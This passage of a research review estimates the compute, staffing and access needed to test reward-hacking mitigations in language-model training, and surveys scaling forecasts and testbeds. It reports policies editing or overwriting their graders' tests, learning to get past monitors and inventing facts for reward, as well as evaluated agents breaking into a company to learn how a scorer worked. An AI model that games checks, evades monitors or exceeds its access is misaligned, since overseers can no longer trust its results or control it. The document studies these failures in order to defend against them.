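Memory is the easiest requirement to estimate. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, while running one takes 2. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter policy therefore takes about 112 GB. PPO adds a value model that predicts the expected score, which takes another 112 GB if it is the same size. The frozen starting policy and a 7-billion-parameter proxy add 14 GB each, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the size that Aouad and colleagues used, adds 140 GB. The total is 392 GB before the policy generates any responses, and four A100s hold 320 GB. The group can save responses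 and score them with the gold model later, which reduces the total to 252 GB, but the scoring still takes GPU time. It can also split models across GPUs or move parts of them to ordinary memory, though this is often slower.

Small-scale experiments can fit on one GPU. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies against a language-model judge, with the trainer, response generator and judge sharing a single 96 GB card. The whole study took about 242 GPU-hours, including 25 for pilots, so a group with one such card could repeat it in less than two weeks. Each main run had only 300 training steps and took 4.8 hours on average. Runs in which one exploit took over finished in 2.7 hours because their responses were shorter, while the others took 5.5 to 7 hours. An effective mitigation could therefore double the GPU time needed for its arm of the experiment.

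This problem is worse for runs that must pass the peak, because a good mitigation moves the peak further away. In the best-of-n example with invented coefficients, the mitigation moved the peak from about 1,400 draws per prompt to about 24 million. For 1,000 prompts, at the rate Coste and colleagues estimated, reaching the peak takes about 80 GPU-hours without the mitigation and about 1.35 million with it. No group would pay for that, so the experimenters would stop early and could report only that they had not yet seen a decline. Reinforcement learning can push a policy that far with less compute, but every arm needs its own training run.

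Some mitigations also make each step slower. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), the method took 1.8, 3.0 and 4.2 times as long as the unmodified baseline on three simulated control tasks. These tasks were tiny by language-model standards, and the overhead for a large policy could be quite different. An equal-compute comparison would have to let the baseline use the extra compute too, perhaps for more tuning or a larger reward model.

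Most of the remaining cost comes from tuning and repeats. If every arm gets a search over settings, and its best setting then gets several new seeds, then

total cost = arms × (settings tried + seeds) × GPU-hours per run

An experiment with six arms needs 84 runs if each arm gets nine runs to try different settings and five more to repeat the best setting with different seeds. On four GPUs, those runs take a little over a month at 40 GPU-hours each, almost a year at 400, and about 38 years at 16,000. Five seeds can also be too few to detect a difference between arms. If two arms differ by one standard deviation of the variation between seeds, a standard calculation calls for about 16 seeds per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they differ by two standard deviations, about four seeds per arm are enough.

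Published budgets suggest that such estimates are too low. A helpfulness-and-safety run in *GD²PO* (2026) took about 64 GPU-hours (8 hours on eight GPUs), compared with the 40 assumed here for a small run. The experiments reported in *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training policies to give more varied answers, used roughly 1,850 GPU-hours, but the whole project used 4,500, including preliminary and failed runs. At the same ratio, the three top-ranked experiments would need about 8,500 GPU-hours instead of 3,480.

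*POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies, ran 25 seeds of every experiment and used 145,000 GPU-hours in total, or about four years on four GPUs. Based on the running times listed in the paper, the seeds for its own method on the six main benchmarks took only about 3,200 GPU-hours. The rest went to everything else, including tuning that was left out of the paper. Most groups cannot repeat runs that freely. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a policy of only 410 million parameters and ran eight seeds in most settings, but had to stop at four in one setting for lack of compute.

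### Approvals, staff and annotators

A group that wins access to a hosted model or a public cluster may still have to wait for its own university's permission to use it. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, calls this the authorization gap. She recorded the terms of 15 publicly documented programs on 19 September 2026 and kept those that offered frontier models or AI-capable compute, named academic or nonprofit researchers as eligible, published their terms openly, and were still taking applications or planned another round. Ten qualified: six from AI laboratories, three from universities or a consortium, and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The ten were then classified in two separate passes, each assisted by a language model, using a codebook fixed in advance.

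Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements for institutions, but both passes over the program documents found only three across all ten programs. Nine programs stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and five to seven did not assign liability. In eight or nine, the terms did not clearly let the awardee begin the intended work without further action from the university. That last count includes unclear cases, and the two passes often disagreed on it, so it reflects missing or unclear terms rather than proven obstacles.

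She also followed one award, a 25-seat workspace for her own research team. The university's policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked whether a use limited to public data needed approval, and 18 days later she had received only an automatic ticket number. One case isn't enough to tell how common such delays are, but 18 days is half the time that four GPUs need for the three top-ranked experiments.

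A provider's terms of use can affect a group's measurements. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a 2026 episode in which Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade some responses to users who seemed to be training competing models. The company reversed it after criticism. If a hosted gold judge changed silently in this way, the effect could look like a change in the model under test, so a group is safer with a judge whose weights it holds.

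Academic groups are also short of engineers. Large clusters need specialists in distributed computing, but individuals or small teams do most PhD research in machine learning (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*). Participants at a US workshop described graduate students who spend their time repairing machines and upgrading software (Gil and Jha, 2024, *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*). Skill can make up for some missing hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best training configuration was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median one, and finding it usually took a few hours. However, they measured pretraining, and a setup that runs four or five models together has more ways to go wrong.

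Academic groups need cash to collect human judgments, and a cluster allocation doesn't provide it. At the assumed prices of $1 per comparison and $2 per GPU-hour, 1,000 human comparisons for each of six arms would cost $6,000, nearly as much as the compute for the three top-ranked experiments.

### The case that compute is not the main constraint

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. For their most significant project, 90% of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, and 52% gave large amounts of compute the same rating. If their budget doubled, about half said they would hire people first and about a fifth said they would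 buy compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, and 43% of respondents had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years.

These results apply to the part of the research agenda that needs less compute. A group that cannot run the small experiments on bias substitution or early stopping probably lacks time or an engineer rather than GPUs. But 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, and the heaviest compute users worried most about future access. Gelles and colleagues exempt large foundation models from their conclusion, and a large-scale mitigation test falls within that exception. People also choose projects that fit their hardware, as one respondent described doing on purpose, and experiments they never consider won't be counted as rejected projects.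 The survey also predates ChatGPT and much of today's work on training policies against reward models.

In data from Chen and colleagues, hardware is a poor predictor of citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported GPU capability but only 27% to 32% of citations. After adjustment for topic, year and venue, ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citation rank. These figures are weak evidence about whether small experiments are enough, because a paper on mitigations can collect many citations without showing that its method works on a large policy. Chen and colleagues also measured the largest hardware setup each paper reported, not how long it was used.

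### Public and shared compute

In the United States, the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. That figure counts recipients, not GPU-hours, so we can't tell from it how many could have run a large experiment. An older program, ACCESS, approves small requests quickly but puts large ones through competitive review. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of the national resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The current ACCESS award ends in 2027. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation granted $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, which is still working out how the permanent resource will operate.

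European programs publish the sizes of their compute allocations. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), slides from the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives ranges for two access modes of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes a third mode. The last column of the table below divides each allocation by the 84 runs of the six-arm comparison.

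| EuroHPC access mode | Intended for | Allocation | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | researchers and companies in EU-funded programs | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours over 6 months | about 950 to 4,300, at four GPUs per node |
| Fast Lane | small companies and startups | up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most 3 months | up to about 600 |
| Large Scale | industrial AI applications | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours over 3 to 12 months | about 600 to 28,600 |

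If a group belongs to an EU-funded project, an AI for Science award would cover the full comparison at ten times the small-run compute, with room for failed runs. It would also cover a handful of 16,000 GPU-hour runs, but not 84 of them. Only the upper part of the Large Scale range would cover all 84, and EuroHPC designed that mode for industry. Academics can instead apply through the scientific track of LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call*, which had cut-off dates in April and October 2026 and requires applicants to show that they need a very large allocation and have the capacity to use it.

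Gil and Jha report that a similar requirement causes difficulty in the United States. Applicants for public compute must describe what they will run and what they expect, which suits exploratory AI research badly, and shared queues can clash with conference deadlines. A mitigation comparison with fixed arms and seeds is easier to describe than most AI research, but the tuning before it is not. A group could do that tuning on its own GPUs or through the smaller Benchmark and Development modes listed in IT4I's *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. Groups can apply for Benchmark Access every month and get a decision within three weeks. Measuring how much compute one run uses would then make the larger application more credible.

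Besiroglu and colleagues argued that national compute should favour work that industry is likely to neglect, including safety research and scrutiny of large models. Independent tests of mitigations would count as both. Britain's AI Research Resource was still a plan when they discussed it, and has since opened with machines in Bristol and Cambridge. Konwinski wants a larger research commons with frontier-scale compute, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, and he does not specify its size, budget or start date.

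## How far can small experiments predict large ones?

Extrapolation is the main way to save compute when testing mitigations. A group does a short run, fits a curve to the results and uses it to predict the results of a longer one. If a run of 4,000 GPU-hours could predict the result of a run of 16,000, the six-arm comparison of 84 runs would need about 340,000 GPU-hours instead of 1.3 million. That would still take almost ten years on four GPUs, so a university group would also have to extrapolate from small models to large ones.

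A curve that fits existing data is weak evidence about results outside the range of that data. The harder test is to choose the curve before collecting data outside that range, which few published studies have done.

### More draws per prompt

The best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues passed this test when they extended it from 1,000 draws per prompt (about 6 nats of KL divergence) to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The test of their reinforcement learning curve was easier. They fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the forecast with the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing complete runs. They had also rejected a formula that behaves more sensibly near the starting policy, because it extrapolated much worse.

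The curve depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence, and sixty times as many draws raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2. In the earlier best-of-n example, the remedy with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 has a gold reward that peaks at 16 nats, or 24 million draws per prompt. A curve with a = 0.85 and b = 0.12 stays within about 0.03 standard deviations of it up to 1,000 draws, a gap that few experiments could detect, but peaks at 12.5 nats, or 760,000 draws. The heights of the two peaks, 1.6 and 1.5, are much closer. A short run can therefore estimate a peak's height much better than the KL divergence at which it occurs.

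Because the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, Gao and colleagues could also make predictions across proxy sizes. In reinforcement learning, they could keep the coefficient a the same for every proxy and let only b vary. The coefficients showed no such clear trend with the number of comparisons.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports finding no satisfactory curve for the proxy score. Its forecasts of that score were too low at high KL for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A developer needs both curves to predict the gap between proxy and gold scores, but only the gold curve extrapolated well.

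Skipping the optimization and judging a proxy by its loss on held-out preferences would take less compute. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak support for this. Raychev and colleagues found evidence against it in their experiments with language-model judges, where training with more accurate judges usually produced worse policies.

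### Longer training runs

Researchers at Meta and several universities spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on forecasting reinforcement learning from its early stages, and describe the work in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained a policy of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Every 100 steps, the policy answered 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and the researchers fitted the pass rate R to the compute C spent so far:

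R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For their longest run, a fit to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and a fit to all 100,000 GPU-hours gave 0.655. The difference of 0.01 is within the researchers' margin of error of 0.02, which they chose because three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way. They also forecast the results of a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of that run matched the results up to 45,000.

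The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same stretch of the 100,000-hour run, which would mean the policy eventually solves every problem. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law gave 0.74 and the sigmoid still gave 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to data from between about 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, which a small group would not have.

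The forecast was also easier than a doubling of compute suggests, because the second half of the run was nearly flat. With the fitted values for that run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the policy had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000.

These results concern pass rates on verifiable mathematics, so they are not evidence that anyone can forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward. The sigmoid can only rise towards its ceiling, so it cannot fit a reward that peaks and then declines. The study does contain a hint of such a gap, because runs with small batches stopped improving on separate benchmarks while their pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising. Even an accurate forecast of that pass rate would not have shown that the benchmark scores had stalled.

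### When the slower method wins

A rank reversal happens when a method that wins at a small scale loses at a larger one. In a clear case from the same study, a batch size of 2,048 trained more slowly than the standard 768 but had a higher ceiling, 0.645 against 0.610. The published parameters are enough to reconstruct both curves, except for the starting pass rate, which is assumed to be 0.35 in the table below.

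| GPU-hours | Pass rate, batch size 768 | Pass rate, batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 34,000 GPU-hours. For starting pass rates from 0.2 to 0.45, they cross between 26,000 and 45,000. A group that compared the scores at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong batch size.

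Fitted curves can in principle predict the reversal before it happens, because the slower run's curve levels off at a higher value. But the slower, large-batch run is harder to forecast because it is further from leveling off. At 16,000 GPU-hours, it has made only 66% of its total gain, compared with 97% for the small-batch run.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had the same difficulty with much smaller models. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained some of them on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning. Most of their runs covered only the early part of the sigmoid, where they say the ceiling can't be identified reliably. So they fitted a straight line to performance against log compute, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Such a line supports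 claims only near the compute budgets that were tested.

Shen and colleagues also found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its success on puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that models with more pretraining improved faster. This complicates small tests of mitigations, because a weakly pretrained policy may increase its proxy reward too slowly to reach the point where the proxy fails.

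Rank reversals are a particular danger for research on overoptimization because a good mitigation often gives up some early gain to reach a higher peak later. The mitigation in the best-of-n example did this, and a comparison on a small budget would have rejected it.

The benefit of a change can also depend on the other training choices. In the Meta experiments, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the baseline's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the final recipe, it made almost no difference for the 8-billion-parameter policy because other changes had already removed the instability it fixes, but it did help the larger mixture-of-experts model. Two groups with different recipes could therefore disagree about a mitigation without either making a mistake.

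### More preference data

Aouad and colleagues extrapolate across amounts of preference data. They begin with a simplified model in which each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of all responses is admissible. A policy learns from M comparisons and may then move at most K nats from its starting point.

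Two separate limits apply to its gain. A policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only about 2pM of those are admissible for a given prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so the best it can do is find the highest reward among those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of a logarithm. Together the limits give

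gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also prove that some policy comes close to this bound. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to get a full ranking. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large M the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. With noisy labels, the gain has the same form but a smaller constant.

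The bound holds for every way of fitting a proxy to the comparisons, so in this model no mitigation can exceed it without more data. For 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, the bound is a gain of 4.9σ, but even a perfect proxy would gain at most 4.2σ by choosing the best of 8,192 responses. The paper's experiments went up to 8,192 responses, so they could test only how the gain grows with M.

The largest dataset contained 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasingly large portions of it, ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. With clean labels, √log M, where M is the amount of training data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks (R²), while a straight line in M explained only about half. When the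 researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the figure for √log M fell to 95% or 96%.

These percentages measure how closely the curve matches the points used to fit it, and the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy had only ten points. K was not part of the fit because the researchers chose the best n for every proxy. They tested only the data half of the formula. The other half relies on Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence.

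Suppose data is the limit and a developer has 100,000 comparisons. Collecting ten times as many would raise the predicted gain by about 10%, because √(ln 1,000,000 / ln 100,000) = √(13.8/11.5) ≈ 1.10. At the assumed price of $1 per comparison, the additional data would cost $900,000. A mitigation that raised the peak by 10% with the existing data would be worth the same amount, which is a useful standard for judging modest improvements.

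The 10% is a rough extrapolation beyond the 300,000 comparisons Aouad and colleagues tested. If only 1% of responses are admissible for each prompt, the same formula gives about 15%. If the gain grows with log M itself, which fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, the figure is 20%. Their fitted lines also include an intercept, and a negative intercept would raise the percentage further.

### Larger models

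A mitigation test on a small policy is useful mainly if its result carries over to a larger one. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this kind of prediction for mathematics. They trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family and found that the logarithm of the error rate fell in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The slope k grew with the number of parameters N and then levelled off:

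k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

With K_max and N₀ fitted to the models of up to 32 billion parameters, the formula closely predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. Models from the Llama 3 family followed the same formula with different coefficients.

Even here the ranking changed with compute. The 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because a smaller model gets more training steps for the same compute. If the straight line continued, the error rate would eventually reach zero, but the pass rates in the Meta experiments levelled off near 0.65. Tan and colleagues' law probably describes the steep part of training and fails later.

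The results outside mathematics matter more for mitigations. Training on mathematics brought little gain in code and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A law for the trained task does not predict such side effects. The evidence on how overoptimization itself changes with policy size is much thinner, because Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, and two points cannot show whether a trend is curved.

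### Where the curves break

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) show how such a trend can bend. They trained agents in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and fitted scaling laws to runs of up to 10^17 floating-point operations. They compared agents pairwise on the same game levels and computed Elo ratings, as in chess. Predictions of the average game score failed badly with more compute. Predictions of Elo ratings did better, missing by about 6 percentage points of win rate at ten times the compute and about 11 at a hundred times.

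In Craftax, however, the larger of two models led at 10^14 operations, trailed at 3 × 10^14 and led again at 10^15. The researchers suspect that the agents changed strategy, first earning rewards by fighting enemies, then giving that up once they learned to enter a dungeon, which was worth more. An agent that swaps one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model had the advantage because it can play more of the game with the same compute. Because this depends on how the game distributes its rewards, Zheng and colleagues argue that not every environment has a scaling law.

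Policies that tamper with their tests can change strategy in a similar way. Wu and Tang's models made mostly honest attempts for a time before they returned to tampering, and a forecast based on that period would have predicted honest behaviour.

The best training settings also shift with scale. In Zheng and colleagues' laws, ten times the compute raises the best batch size by a factor of 2.5 in Starpilot and 1.8 in Craftax. A group that tunes a mitigation on short runs and reuses the settings in a long one may blame the mitigation for poor results caused by the batch size.

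Some recipes collapse late in training. In the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's did so after 6,000. In both cases, the policy's responses had grown until too many of them hit the length limit. When that share reached 10% to 15%, performance usually fell and did not recover unless the researchers intervened. A sigmoid fitted to the first 3,000 GPU-hours would not predict either collapse, so a group that extrapolates should track the share of cut-off responses as well as the reward. Stability in a small model also doesn't guarantee stability in a larger one. With the GSPO training algorithm, runs on the 8-billion-parameter policy sometimes diverged but recovered after a restart from an earlier checkpoint, while restarts did not help on the larger model.

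Small runs provide no data on behaviours that only a capable policy can produce, such as deliberately manipulating its proxy reward. They therefore cannot show whether such behaviour will make larger runs depart from the fitted curves, because a policy too weak to manipulate the proxy produces the same curve whether or not a stronger one would.

### Predicting when hacking starts

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to forecast the onset of reward hacking before training begins. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's responses exploit a loophole. How often the untrained policy already hacks was an unreliable predictor, since some policies that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach onset.

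Their simulator replaces the policy with a small table. For every training prompt, it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, will hack, or will do neither. One simulated training step works as follows:

1. The simulator takes the prompts that the planned recipe would use at that step and draws the planned number of responses for each one from its stored probabilities.
2. It counts the correct, hacking and other responses in the batch.
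3. It updates the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts outside the batch, because a hack that earns reward on one problem makes hacking more likely on others.

In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens existing habits and β adds new ones. Both depend on the counts in the batch. Deng and colleagues learned this dependence from real reference runs by choosing the values that made the recorded behaviour most likely. (The actual code updates the logarithms of the probabilities and also accounts for the learning rate.) To forecast a new recipe, they sample responses from the untrained policy to fill the table, then run the simulation 100 times, which gives a range of possible onset steps.

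The experiments used LeetCode programming problems with two known loopholes. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then used it to predict the results of eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter one, without using data from any of the eight. They ran each recipe with ten seeds, held out five of the runs to check the forecasts, and used the other five as a rival predictor.

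| Predictor | Median error in the typical onset step | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The simulator predicted onset better than real runs of the same recipe because onset varies so much between seeds that five runs give a poor estimate of its median. Its advantage nearly disappeared for early onsets, which matter most to a developer deciding when to stop. In predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, the simulator had an error of 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the real runs. The rank correlation also covers only eight recipes, so a few changes in their order would alter it considerably.

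The whole dataset took about 9,000 GPU-hours for 325 runs, or 28 per run on average, so ten reference runs with the smaller model should take less than 300. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to search for better orders for the same problems. In real training, the orders it selected delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6%. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, as did sampling more responses per prompt.

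These forecasts are limited to prompts from the same pool as the reference runs and to hacks that a detector already recognizes. Deng and colleagues varied model size, problem order, number of responses and learning rate, but their main tests did not include a mitigation. A mitigation that changes the reward would change how the policy responds to a successful hack, so the simulator would need reference runs with the mitigation in place.

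The jump from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is also small compared with the jump to a frontier model. Deng and colleagues mention METR's 2026 investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. No reference run with a small model would contain such an attack, and the simulator could not generate one on its own.

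### Claims that a small run can support

How much a small run can prove depends on the claim. The table below assumes that the group chose its curve before seeing the distant points and that the run showed no sign of instability.

| Claim | When a small run supports it |
|---|---|
| This recipe will continue along its curve | Up to about twice the compute, or about 30% further in d for best-of-n |
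| The gold reward will peak at about this height | When the run comes close to the peak, though its position stays uncertain |
| Mitigation A beats mitigation B at this budget | With enough seeds to separate them |
| Mitigation A will beat B at a much larger budget | When both arms have made most of their gain and their predicted ceilings differ by more than the error between repeated runs |
| The ranking will hold for larger policies | Only with at least three policy sizes, and only a little beyond the largest |
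| This recipe will start to hack earlier than that one | For known loopholes and the same pool of prompts |
| A mitigation stops exploits that small policies never find | Never |

The requirement in the fourth row is hard to meet for mitigations that work slowly. A group that cannot run the slower arm far enough should report which method is ahead at its own budget and leave the long-run ranking open. It should not drop the slower arm for good, because a mitigation that trails on a small budget may still win later. But if a mitigation's gold reward collapses on a small budget, the run has already passed its peak, and more compute spent on the same recipe would lower the gold reward further.

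## What should a shared open testbed contain?

A ranking of mitigations can be trusted at larger sizes only if someone has compared the methods at three or more policy sizes, and few groups have the compute to do that alone. A shared testbed would let groups divide the work by testing their mitigations on the same fixed set of models, rewards, prompts, code and reference runs. In the six-arm comparison of 84 runs, a group that could reuse published runs for the other five arms would need only 14 of its own.

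Several testbeds already exist, most of them built in 2026, but they are small and nearly all cover only one of two quite different failures.

### Two tracks

In a reward-model track, a learned reward model or a language-model judge would score open-ended answers, such as summaries or medical advice. People or a larger model would supply the gold reward.

A task track would cover work with checkable results, such as code, where the policy can game the grader but the designers can know exactly whether it solved the task.

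Some mitigations, such as ensembles and locked tests, apply to only one track. KL penalties, early stopping and monitors that flag suspicious responses work in both, so a testbed should run them in both from the same starting checkpoints.

### Graders that a policy can game

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle as its testbed. The policy must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file and a second file checks it, but the policy can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression is correct for the original puzzle. A response that earns the proxy reward but not the true one is a hack, so the hack rate can be measured without a judge.

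Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and only two learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) contained hacks. After further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in more than 96% of final test responses, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. They also tried changed prompts, reward penalties and inoculation prompting as mitigations. Inoculation prompting trains the policy under a prompt that permits the hack, so that it is less likely to cheat without that permission.

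Other researchers have already reused the puzzle. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a learned reward for responses that resemble a set of demonstrations. Even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks, the policy solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained directly on the true reward. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell to almost nothing. The puzzle's true reward is exact, so the experiment could include the policy trained on it, which shows the most a mitigation could gain.

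*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, introduced two environments for Qwen3-4B. In one, the policy can overwrite the tests for its code. In the other, it earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient. The paper compared inoculation prompting with two mitigations that act on responses a monitor flags as hacks. The best arms performed about as well as a policy trained without the loophole and did not hack significantly more. But results varied between runs, and imperfect monitors made mitigation harder.

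The abstract describes the two monitor-based methods in almost the same words, as penalizing flagged responses and as negatively rewarding them. Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, a funding page for what appears to be an early stage of the same project, lists penalties and screening, so one of the two is probably screening, which drops flagged responses from training. That stage cost $7,909, including $7,025 for rented GPUs. At the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the GPU money would buy about 3,500 GPU-hours, as much as the three top-ranked experiments. One user writes on the page that the code replicates.

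*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies the same two loopholes and a third, with ten seeds per arm. In the coding environment, true success means passing every test with the loophole closed. In the medical environment, each question comes with a suggested diagnosis that is wrong half the time, and a physician's answer is the reference. In the third, the policy writes short biographies and can raise its score for detail by inventing facts.

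All the untreated coding runs ended in hacking, and so did most runs with a basic monitor. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it was during training, because the policies learned to get past it. Simulated monitors with only 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. The simulated monitors made random mistakes, which gave the policies no pattern to learn.

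Wong and colleagues then tried more sensitive monitors, easier training problems and a more capable judge in the other two environments. With a judge as monitor, hacking fell by 23 percentage points in the medical environment, with no loss of performance, and by 86 points in the biography environment. With a monitor that reads the policy's internal activations, hacking in the biography environment fell by only 9 points. The ICML abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper reports only that hacking returned to its pre-training rate in some arms, and the results for the activation monitor support this weaker claim.

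EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a testbed with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier gives the true result. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3 policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced little hacking unless the policies were prompted to hack. Some apparent hacks were honest but buggy solutions that passed because the flawed verifier tested too little.

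EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, then fine-tuned models on 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%. A mitigation tested only on Qwen could look effective in djinn simply because Qwen rarely hacked unless asked.

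### Judges with a planted bias

The reward-model track has fewer ready-made testbeds. Most studies of learned reward models follow the design of Gao and colleagues but choose their own gold model, proxies and prompts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, released one called CHERRL. A judge model scores each response against a written list of criteria, and the testbed adds a known bias:

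proxy score = clean score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the response contains the planted feature and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features are certain words, a certain layout, blessing phrases and self-praise. The testbed records the clean score separately, so researchers can see when the proxy diverges from it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical prompts, with one bias in the reward at a time. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. On the instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7, a policy trained without a bias scored 33.3, and a policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7.

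They also measured whether each feature was already associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. They used the odds ratio, which is above 1 when a feature is more common in successful answers than in failed ones. Among the instruction-following runs, the bias with an odds ratio of 1.09 took hold at step 116, the one with 0.86 at step 301 and the one with 0.53 at step 478. The medical runs followed the same order. Six runs are few, but the pattern is plausible, since training towards good answers would also make the features that accompany them more common.

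CHERRL's clean score is a weak gold standard because the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, acts as both judges, so any bias the model has also enters the clean score. The planted bonus is also large. Adding the feature to a worthless answer earns as much as improving that answer to a clean score of 0.5, the threshold for success. The CHERRL paper uses the testbed to study how hacking starts and to test an agent that detects it in training logs, but does not compare mitigations.

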